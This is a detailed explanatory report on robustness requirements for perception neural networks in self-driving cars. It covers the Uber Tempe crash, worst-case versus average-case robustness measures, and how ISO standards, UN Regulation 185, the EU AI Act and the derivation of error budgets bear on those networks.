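# Robustness requirements for neural networks in self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems

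## What a driving network does and what robustness means

A self-driving car uses neural networks, called perception networks, to identify lanes, signs, free space, other vehicles and people in data from its cameras, lidar and radar. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training the network on examples instead of writing rules. Robustness is how well a network maintains its required performance under a stated set of changes to its input or surroundings, such as fog or a sticker on a stop sign. Robustness matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people.

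### From sensor data to the brake

Each sensor supplies something that the others lack. Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects in three dimensions by timing reflected laser pulses. Cameras record colour and text, so the car needs them for traffic lights and signs. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The industry has argued for years over whether cameras alone are enough. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the driverless taxi operator Waymo, argues firmly for using all three.

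*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design, in which software processes sensor data in four steps. Perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been approaching at about 44 mph, with its automated system on and an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* contains the system's log, which shows almost moment by moment how the system processed data about her.

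| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
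| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected the woman when the car was still more than 100 metres away. The problems began with classification and tracking. A tracker links detections from one moment to the next and uses that history to estimate an object's speed and heading. Uber's software discarded the history whenever an object's label changed, so after each change it again treated the woman as a stationary object, or as a vehicle or bicycle that would stay in its lane. It never predicted the path of a person walking steadily across the road.

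At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner produced a path around her. At 1.2 seconds that path no longer worked, and avoiding her required harder braking or steering than Uber's design allowed. The software then held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The design ruled out maximum braking when it could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it.

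Self-driving cars now use neural networks for much of perception, and increasingly for prediction and planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one current design. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode detail labels don't capture. A vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Both feed another network that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law.

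End-to-end systems go further and map sensor data straight to a path or driving commands, with all the parts trained together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "overloaded" because many systems described this way keep internal steps for perception and prediction. They differ from the classical design mainly in that engineers train every step toward the final driving behaviour. Waymo objects that it is hard to tell how a pure end-to-end system reaches a decision. A system that outputs only a path is also harder to test for robustness. An assessor can compare a perception output such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead" with the truth, but with only a path, the assessor has to check whether it stayed clear of the pedestrian. Training is making a similar shift, from perception accuracy toward consistency with planning and safety, according to *A Survey on End-to-End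 Autonomous Driving Training* (2026).

### Training, averages and rare inputs

To train a perception network, engineers collect many inputs $x$, such as camera images, and attach the correct answer $y$ to each. A loss function $\ell$ gives a number for how wrong the output $h(x)$ of network $h$ is. An algorithm then adjusts the network in small steps to shrink the average loss over all $N$ examples:

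$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Every example normally has the same weight in that average. Suppose a million test images include 100 that show a person pushing a bicycle. A network that misses all 100 and gets everything else right is 99.99% accurate. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that safety engineers instead define risk as how often a situation occurs multiplied by how severe its consequences are. Ordinary training accounts only for frequency. Engineers can add severity by giving dangerous cases more weight or repeating them in the data, but they first have to know which cases are dangerous.

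The average also describes only the conditions that produced the examples. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the manufacturer's statement of the roads, speeds, weather and light in which it is supposed to work. Uber's ODD in Tempe covered mapped urban and rural roads up to 45 mph, in any light, without heavy rain or snow, and the fatal crossing happened within it. An ODD is written in words, and Abrecht and colleagues argue that no such description can specify everything that affects the pixels, from the texture of a coat to the angle of the sun.

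Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network receives in use and its training data, and it can occur even when the car stays within its operational design domain (ODD). Electric scooters caused a shift when they appeared on streets, because many existing datasets did not contain them, so a network would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. An ageing camera can also cause a shift, even if the street has not changed.

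### Robustness as a relation

A claim that a network is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the network, a set of changes and the level of performance the network maintains under them. For example, one could claim that a given network still detects 99% of pedestrians within 50 metres in fog, down to a stated visibility.

The performance level has to be measured against the correct answers. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) gives a common formal definition, under which a classifier is robust at an input if the label it assigns stays the same for every permitted change to that input. This definition measures stability but not correctness, so a network that never detects anyone would satisfy it.

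Two formulas, both set out by Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, avoid that problem because they compare the output with the correct answer $y$. Write $\delta$ for a change to the input. The average-case loss is the expected loss when changes arrive at random with known frequencies $r$:

$$L_{\text{average}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\big]\Big]$$

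The worst-case loss takes, for each input separately, the most damaging change in a permitted set $\Delta$, and only then averages over inputs:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

A small example shows how much they can differ. Two networks are tested on 100 photographs of pedestrians, with each photograph shown under the same 100 equally likely changes, such as slight differences in blur or noise. A miss counts as 1 and a detection as 0. Network A misses the first photograph only under the first change, the second only under the second change, and so on to the hundredth. Network B misses five of the photographs under every change and never misses the other 95.

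| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in 10,000 combinations | 100 | 500 |
| Average-case loss | 1% | 5% |
| Photographs with at least one damaging change | 100 | 5 |
| Worst-case loss | 100% | 5% |

Network A is five times better in random conditions but useless against an opponent who can search for the right change. The measured loss also depends on where the maximum is placed in the formula. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) defined adversarial robustness with the minimum accuracy taken outside the average. Read literally, this applies the same change to all inputs, which gives Network A a loss of 1% because no single change spoils more than one photograph.

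Robey and colleagues propose a compromise that counts an input as a failure only if more than a tolerated share $\rho$ of the changes cause an error. Network A has no failures when $\rho$ is 1% but fails on every photograph when $\rho$ is 0.5%. The jump is this sharp only because the example is simplified, but it illustrates an objection in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) that the tolerance is another number someone has to justify. The paper also treats the quantitative definition of robustness as an open problem.

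The robustness of real networks can vary this much with the set of changes tested. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to classify German traffic signs. They counted a sign as robust to a set of changes only if no change they tried from that set produced a wrong label. On this measure, both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation, and shifts in brightness and hue. When every pixel could change independently by a small amount, virtually no signs stayed robust for the network that was 99.0% accurate on unaltered images, while about half did for the network that was 97.4% accurate. Accuracy on unaltered images therefore did not predict which network was more robust to these changes. The researchers had limited resources and expected carmakers' networks to do better on average.

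An average weighted by how often each condition occurs is suitable for measuring robustness to fog and glare, because weather arises independently of the network's weaknesses. Work on adversarial examples (inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause an error) uses the worst case because an attacker looks for those weaknesses. The average can still be misleading for weather, since a network that fails only in dense fog can perform well over a year and yet be dangerous throughout a foggy morning.

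### Why a network is never safe by itself

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a given set of unaltered test data. Reliability is consistent performance over time, so a network that works every dry day for a year is reliable in dry weather even if it fails in rain. Security is the whole system's protection against attackers, including those who never alter the road scene. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists as one threat an attacker who inserts manipulated images into the training data. The paper also separates robustness from generalisation, which is performance on rare or novel inputs. The distinction is hard to draw on the road, where an image of a pedestrian half hidden by snow is both degraded and unusual.

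Safety is a property of the whole car in traffic. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, and it lists poor robustness to varying sensor input among their causes. Such a hazard can begin with a weakness in a component, which the standard calls a functional insufficiency. A triggering condition, which is some circumstance on the road, activates the weakness and the component gives a wrong output. That output, alone or with others, may then contribute to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle.

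Abrecht and colleagues, of the supplier Bosch, apply the chain to a stop sign of a design missing from the network's training data. The gap in the training data is the source of the weakness, the unfamiliar sign is the triggering condition, and the failure to recognise it is the wrong output. If the car drives on, that is hazardous behaviour. If the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop, the car stops and no hazard follows, even though the network still made an error. *Helping self-driving cars become reliable chauffeurs* (2022), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, concludes more generally that a network on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, since its errors affect the world only through the rest of the vehicle.

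The chain also applies to deliberate attacks. Abrecht and colleagues use as a triggering condition an adversarial patch, which is a pattern that someone places in the scene to make a network err. ISO 21448 itself, however, leaves cybersecurity threats to another standard.

In the Tempe crash, the system's wrong outputs were its changing labels for the pedestrian. They contributed to the crash because the tracker erased her history when the label changed and a rule delayed braking by one second. The NTSB also found that the design made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, a weakness that no amount of training would have removed. ISO 21448 would class this as an insufficiency of specification rather than a limit on technical performance. Uber later kept the tracking history when labels changed and removed the one-second delay. When it replayed the crash data through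 the new software, the system classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because Uber changed several things at once, the replay does not show which of them would have saved her.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The consequences of a wrong output depend partly on whether a person or the system is monitoring the road. ISO uses the common scale of automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while the driver monitors the road and steps in when needed. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, and a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, driverless operation, the system also provides the fallback, which is what the vehicle does when it can no longer drive safely. A Level 4 system works only within its operational design domain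 (ODD), while a Level 5 system does not have that limit.

In ISO's Level 2 example, harm occurs only if the perception system errs, the driver is not paying attention, and the camera that monitors the driver fails to detect the inattention. At Level 4, no driver is expected to catch the error, so Pavlitska and colleagues put a perception failure under attack in the worst class for controllability.

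False alarms can be dangerous, as missed objects can. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. Designers of an assistance system can reduce false alarms by accepting some missed objects, because an attentive driver can respond to what the system misses. A driverless car has no such driver, so its network must keep both errors low across the whole ODD, and the car must recognise when it has left that domain.

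Uber's one-second delay relied on the operator to step in, as a driver-assistance system does, although the car was meant to drive itself. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a machine to pay less attention. A driver is therefore a weaker safeguard than the definition of Level 2 suggests. Waymo argues that improving an assistance system step by step does not lead to driverless operation. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but the two kinds of system do have different requirements.

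A driverless car can also hit someone it detected promptly. On January 23, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo travelling at 17 mph struck a nine-year-old girl who ran out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She reported minor injuries. Waymo said, in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), that the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause. If Waymo's description is right, a more robust perception network would have changed little, and the open question is whether 17 mph was a sensible speed for passing a line of stopped cars near a school.

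## What laws and standards demand

Vehicle law mostly regulates the whole car, not the neural networks inside it. The first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to show that their automated driving systems are safe, but let manufacturers decide how robust each network has to be. Engineering standards offer methods for making that decision. The European Union's AI Act has an article that explicitly requires AI systems to be robust, but that article does not apply directly to the systems that drive a car.

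### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, meaning the hardware and software that do all the driving. The two sets have largely the same requirements but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

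Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the text on July 30, 2026, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than one-fifth of them object. That points to the end of January 2027, which agrees with The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month after the vote, but the treaty notice contradicts it. GTR No. 26 became official with the vote, but it does not bind manufacturers by itself. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member country should start adopting some or all of a GTR into national law, or tell the forum in writing why it cannot.

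The central requirement is that a system be free of unreasonable risk and drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". An earlier UN rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, uses the same phrase, and its guidance shows one way to quantify this standard. When another car cuts in, the guidance's model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. If this driver would have avoided the crash, the system should too. But the model assumes that the driver can see the other car, so it doesn't indicate how reliably a network should detect that car in fog.

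Draft guidance for the new rules, summarised by the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers choose their method as long as they explain the choice. They can compare the system with a reference driver or check that it behaves as a careful driver would. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

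The manufacturer must support its safety claim with several kinds of evidence. Auditors check its safety management system, which covers how the company handles risk, trains staff and controls suppliers throughout the driving system's life. Its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, explains why a particular driving system is acceptably safe in its operational design domain (ODD). The supporting tests take place in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. Simulated fog may affect a network differently from real fog, so the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. A late amendment, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires it to document the limits of each set of simulation tools. Authorities can choose to run their own tests. After release, the manufacturer must report serious events quickly and wider trends at regular intervals.

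### Fog, failures and missing numbers

A self-driving system must recognise and respond to relevant objects within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. The draft global technical regulation (GTR) also covers what happens at the limits of the ODD, according to the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026). If the system cannot continue safely, it must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop in a reasonably safe place. The final text calls this a "mitigated risk condition".

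The rules cover reduced visibility largely through the operational design domain (ODD). If a manufacturer includes fog down to 100 metres of visibility, the car has to drive in that fog as well as a careful person would. If the manufacturer excludes fog, the car must detect it and fall back. Leaving a condition out of the ODD doesn't remove the need for robustness, because the car has to detect the fog with the same sensors that the fog degrades.

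The manufacturer must describe how the system responds to failures, whether by using backup parts, using a different kind of sensor, performing a fallback manoeuvre or switching off automated functions. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposes a more specific method, in which each operating mode has its own operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to operate in) and its own list of parts that must be free of faults. A car with a failed radar might then be allowed to continue in clear weather but not in heavy rain.

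Neither UN instrument sets a numerical threshold for the robustness of a perception network, such as a minimum detection rate in fog. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that wrote the rules, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. The annexes do contain other numbers. GlobalAutoRegs lists a deceleration of 4 m/s² in entries on fallback and a requirement to record camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, but neither limits how often the network may be wrong.

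The January draft includes one absolute requirement, that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers and their suppliers, objects that no driving system can guarantee this, given blocked sensors, other people's behaviour and the physics of braking. An absolute rule also gives engineers little help with robustness. They know that a missed pedestrian must not lead to a crash, but not how many brief misses the rest of the system can safely compensate for.

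### What the engineering standards add

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but manufacturers use them to support a safety case. Each standard addresses a different part of the problem when, for example, a camera network misses a pedestrian in fog.

ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards caused by faults, such as a failed memory chip or a programming error. It grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is exposed to the situation and how easily someone could control it. For D, the highest grade, it sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. It offers little guidance for cases where every part works as designed but the network still misses a pedestrian.

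ISO 21448 covers that case. It sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. Khan explains that engineers can test the known unsafe scenarios directly but have to search for the unknown ones through analysis, experiments and driving. A foggy crossing is a known danger, but a reflection in wet tarmac that makes a pedestrian look like part of a bus may stay unknown until a car encounters it. The aim is to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which the manufacturer has to define and justify.

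ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to AI elements in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard. Engineers who follow it derive the network's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, and the network's requirements may need to cover robustness, among other properties. They also treat data as part of the design, with its own requirements and checks. For the foggy crossing, they would need to establish whether the training and test data contain enough pedestrians at the relevant fog densities, distances and light levels. They must then argue that the trained network meets its requirements, and keep checking that argument after release.

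The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes ways to measure the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, surveys statistical tests, experiments and formal methods (mathematical proofs of a network's properties). Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, for instance to check that an output stays stable over a defined range of inputs. The series applies to neural networks in any industry and sets no pass mark for driving. A manufacturer that follows all of these standards must still choose its own maximum miss rate.

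### Whether a sticker counts as a cyberattack

Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can make a network misread it without touching the car or its software. Two sets of cybersecurity rules might cover such an attack. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) describes how to analyse threats and protect a vehicle throughout its life. UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval, and in the EU it has applied to all new cars since July 2024. The regulation requires the manufacturer to have a certified cybersecurity management system and to assess and treat the risks to each vehicle type.

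Regulation No. 155 defines cybersecurity in terms of "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and its annex lists examples such as forged messages, malicious software updates and manipulated vehicle data. No entry mentions an altered road sign. The closest entry covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, but it appears under a heading about the connectivity of vehicle functions and fits a laser pointed at a lidar better than a sticker on a sign.

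The list is not exhaustive, however, and the manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk. Attacks on sign recognition are well known, so an approval authority could reasonably ask how the manufacturer has dealt with them. ISO/SAE 21434 can also apply to the sticker, because it covers a vehicle's functions as well as its components. Engineers can treat correct sign recognition as something to protect, and the sticker as a way of corrupting it. The cybersecurity rules can therefore cover the sticker, but they don't clearly require a manufacturer to test for it.

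This can leave a gap between teams. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so safety engineers may leave a sticker on a stop sign to their security colleagues, who may be looking for break-ins instead. A sticker that a child put there for fun is also hard to classify, even if it has the same effect on the network. The UN's driver benchmark avoids this problem because it covers the car's behavior whatever the cause, and a competent and careful driver stops at a stop sign that has a few stickers on it.

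### European approval and the AI Act

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs EU approval of the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It combines performance requirements with tests, a safety management audit and reporting after release. Manufacturers must set measurable limits for the system's operational design domain (ODD), and the system must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog and light.

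Unlike the UN rules, the regulation also gives a numerical example of an acceptance criterion, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The figure covers the whole driving system, so a manufacturer still has to work out how much of that risk to allow for perception errors, and how much of that share to allow for errors in fog.

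For most uses, EU approval has been limited to small series of no more than 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. In a 2026 amendment, the Commission begins lifting that limit, first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, because it considers this technology ready for large-scale use.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, seems at first to add a direct robustness requirement. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", such as a sticker made to fool an image classifier. A pedestrian detector in a driverless car would normally count as high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers safety components of products that need outside assessment under listed EU laws.

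Article 2(2), however, exempts high-risk systems from most of the Act, including Article 15, when they are in products covered by certain older laws, such as those on vehicle type approval. Only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply to these systems, along with a limited provision on regulatory test environments. A carmaker therefore has no direct duty under Article 15 to make its pedestrian detector robust, and an approval authority cannot refuse approval simply because the detector fails to meet that article.

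The requirement can still affect cars through later vehicle rules. Article 109 requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it adopts new implementing rules on automated vehicles that involve AI safety components. Article 107 does the same for certain acts under the general type-approval law. The phrase "take into account" lets the Commission adapt the requirements. Regulation 2022/1426 predates the AI Act by two years. Until the Commission writes robustness requirements into vehicle law, Article 15 affects the design of these cars only indirectly.

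The exemption does not cover a dashboard chatbot, which is not a safety component and may have to tell people that they are talking to a machine. It also does not cover AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, such as software that controls signals. The Act lists that use separately as high-risk, so Article 15 can apply to the software that controls a traffic light but not to the network in a car that detects the light.

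### How the United States, China and aviation differ

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without government approval before sale. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The law requires the standards to be objective, and none sets a required level of perception performance for driverless cars. NHTSA has instead been changing old rules that assume a human driver, for example by proposing to drop the required gear display in automated vehicles without manual controls. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and testing, and is taking comments until July 31, 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. States set their own conditions for driving on their roads.

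China is moving towards more detailed national requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its representative told a UN working group in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds further provisions. When China's industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025, it restricted each to certain roads and a maximum speed.

Aviation guidance covers the network itself in much more detail. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning that assists or works alongside people. An applicant following this guidance has to define the operating conditions for both the machine-learning component and the larger system, and show that the data cover those conditions. The applicant also has to check that the trained model stays stable under small changes and performs adequately in adverse conditions.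 The applicant then does further checks on the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, because converting a network for that hardware can change its outputs.

The EASA paper doesn't set one robustness threshold for all networks either. Applicants derive the required performance from what would happen if the component failed. In large aircraft, the most serious failures must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has shown that a neural network can meet that figure on a busy street, and the paper does not cover the most advanced levels of automation. Car rules could still borrow its specific questions about the data and the trained model.

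### Process rules or fixed tests

Regulation No. 157, for example, sets fixed numerical requirements. At 60 km/h, the car must keep at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle ahead and have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal research site. Every manufacturer has to meet the same numbers, and an outsider can check whether a car does. Fixed numbers were practical partly because the regulation originally covered a narrow task, keeping in lane at up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

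*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the GTR's safety case as an alternative to a single performance metric. The safety case can cover a robotaxi in a city and a truck on a motorway without requiring the same sensors or tests for both. A short list of fixed tests can also give false confidence, because engineers may tune a system to pass them. The choice of tests matters too, since a regulator who had tested Berghoff and colleagues' traffic-sign networks only against noise, rotation and brightness would have missed how fragile one of them was to small changes in individual pixels.

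The main objection to process rules is that a company can follow good procedures and still build a network that fails to detect people in the rain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that regulating a process does not create a minimum level of safety. It also complains that the GTR doesn't define how many scenarios are enough, which could leave manufacturers with an "infinite test space". Consumer Reports likewise wants objective criteria, and worries that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" without independent review.

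The two groups disagree about who should check safety claims. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment. The Alliance opposes government review before release in the United States, and argues that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases as deeply as the GTR calls for. Its members would benefit from avoiding that review, but the concern about expertise is serious. The Alliance prefers objective standards, yet it quotes NHTSA as saying that the necessary data, methods and metrics do not yet exist. If regulators waited for those metrics and also gave up advance review, manufacturers would face no binding test of perception in the meantime.

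The UN rules have weaknesses that their supporters are still trying to fix. Britain has found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Japan wants the forum to consider whether end-to-end systems need separate rules, because investigators may struggle to find out why one made a mistake. The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system" that would regulate data, training and model changes through company processes, without specific tests for AI. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

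Regulators could combine the two approaches by using fixed tests to set a minimum for well-known dangers, such as a pedestrian crossing a dark road in the rain, and safety cases for situations that nobody can list in advance, to which they are better suited. The idea has public support in the United States, where 59% of adults in a Consumer Reports survey strongly favoured a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat favoured one. The UN forum has time to consider it, since draft amendments are due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For now, each manufacturer has to decide how often its network may miss such a pedestrian and convince an assessor that the rate is low enough.

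## Turning a road hazard into a testable requirement

Engineers set a limit on how often a network may miss a pedestrian by starting with the harm and working back to the network. They name the hazard, rate it, trace it to a perception output, state the conditions in which that output must be right, set an error budget and choose a measure. For example, a driverless car travelling through a town at 50 km/h might hit someone crossing the road because its network did not recognise them in time.

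### Rating hazards and threats

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a procedure from ISO 26262, covers unintended harm. Engineers define the system, list its functions and ask how each could go wrong in each driving situation. They grade every resulting hazard from A to D and write a safety goal for it. The pedestrian case gets a D because it has the top rating for severity, exposure and controllability. A collision at 50 km/h can kill, cars meet pedestrians on almost every urban trip, and a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to brake.

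The wording of a hazard can change its grade. If an analyst writes "hits a pedestrian in dense fog", exposure falls because dense fog is rare, and the grade may fall with it. Splitting one hazard into enough rare situations could lower every grade without making anyone safer. It is better to rate the hazard broadly and deal with fog later, as a condition.

The grade also sets how much care developers must take to avoid systematic faults, as *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025), a German text on designing automated vehicles, explains. But the grade's limit on random faults does not apply when a network misses a pedestrian in fog, because the network will make the same mistake whenever it receives the same image. Engineers have to derive the network's permitted miss rate separately.

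Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434, deals with deliberate harm. It starts with an asset, which is something worth protecting, such as the list of objects that the network passes to the planner. Engineers describe how an attacker could corrupt the asset, rate the impact and feasibility of the attack, and decide whether to reduce the risk or accept it. Feasibility, or how hard the attack would be to carry out, replaces HARA's estimate of how often a dangerous situation arises.

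Pavlitska and colleagues combine the two procedures into a workflow that starts from a single description of a camera-based perception system. They apply it to five limitations of neural networks.

| Limitation | Hazard in HARA | Example threat in TARA | Feasibility | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | Car hits an object in unfamiliar conditions | Attacker places an unfamiliar object in the road | Medium | High |
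| Slow computation | Car brakes or steers too late | Flickering lights slow perception down | Medium | Medium |
| Poor explainability | Failures stay hidden during operation | Attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium | Medium |
| Implausible outputs | False obstacle causes a wrong manoeuvre | Attacker inserts an object with an unrealistic shape | Low | Medium |
| Poor robustness | Crafted input causes a crash or a missed object | Sticker on a vehicle makes the network see empty road | Medium | High |

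The joint analysis helps bring safety and security teams together, because both have to consider the same weakness. But Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the ratings by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. Their HARA entry for robustness also covers only crafted inputs and leaves bad weather under generalisation. Exposure to these inputs is hard to rate, because an attacker decides when they occur. The workflow ranks the dangers, but engineers still have to write the requirements. Its safety goals, such as "reliable detection and classification of objects", contain no numbers, so no test could show that a network had failed to meet them.

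### From the hazard to a perception output

Many perception errors are harmless. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) counts an error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision, making the car brake hard for nothing or fail to brake when it should. Failing to detect a parked bicycle behind a fence would not count.

Even a safety-relevant error causes a crash only in certain traffic. Oboril and colleagues, who work at Intel and the driving-technology company Mobileye, therefore multiply the rate of such errors, $\lambda_p$, by the probability $p_S$ that the car is in a situation where the error leads to a collision. They add up the result for errors that overstate the danger (type 1) and errors that understate it (type 2):

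$$\lambda = \lambda_{p_1}\,p_{S_1} + \lambda_{p_2}\,p_{S_2}$$

Using recorded traffic on German highways, they calculate that a car needs a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour to average a million hours between collisions. Errors can be more frequent than collisions because often there is nothing close enough to hit. The calculation assumes that errors and dangerous situations occur independently. Fog can violate this assumption by degrading the network's performance and hiding hazards until they are close. The model allows separate rates for different driving profiles, so engineers could give fog its own profile.

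In the pedestrian example, the relevant output is a report of a pedestrian, with a position, early enough for the car to stop. The numbers that follow are illustrative. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car that takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 6.9 + 16.1 \approx 23 \text{ metres}$$

If the pedestrian becomes visible at 60 metres, the car can travel 37 metres before it has to start reacting. That takes about 2.7 seconds, during which a camera recording at 10 frames per second captures 26 complete frames.

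These figures depend heavily on the conditions. In fog that hides the pedestrian until the car is 30 metres away, the network gets only 5 frames at 50 km/h. At 30 km/h the car can stop in 10 metres, and the network gets 24 frames. Slowing down restores almost all the frames lost to the fog, so a requirement for the network has to state the car's speed.

### Why errors in single frames do not multiply

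Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all 26 frames would be 0.1²⁶, or 10⁻²⁶, which is negligible even for a large fleet.

The figure is worthless because the causes of a miss last longer than one frame. Fog that hides a pedestrian in one image usually hides them in the next, and an adversarial patch on a coat stays there for all 26 frames. A 10% miss rate per frame could describe a network that occasionally loses each pedestrian for an instant, or one that misses the same one pedestrian in ten in every frame.

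A slightly better model includes a share $c$ of encounters in which some condition blinds the network throughout. With a miss rate of $p$ per frame in the remaining encounters, the probability of missing a pedestrian completely is

$$P = c + (1-c)\,p^{26}$$

If $c$ is one in 10,000, then $P$ is also one in 10,000 for practical purposes. Cutting $p$ from 10% to 1% would not noticeably change $P$.

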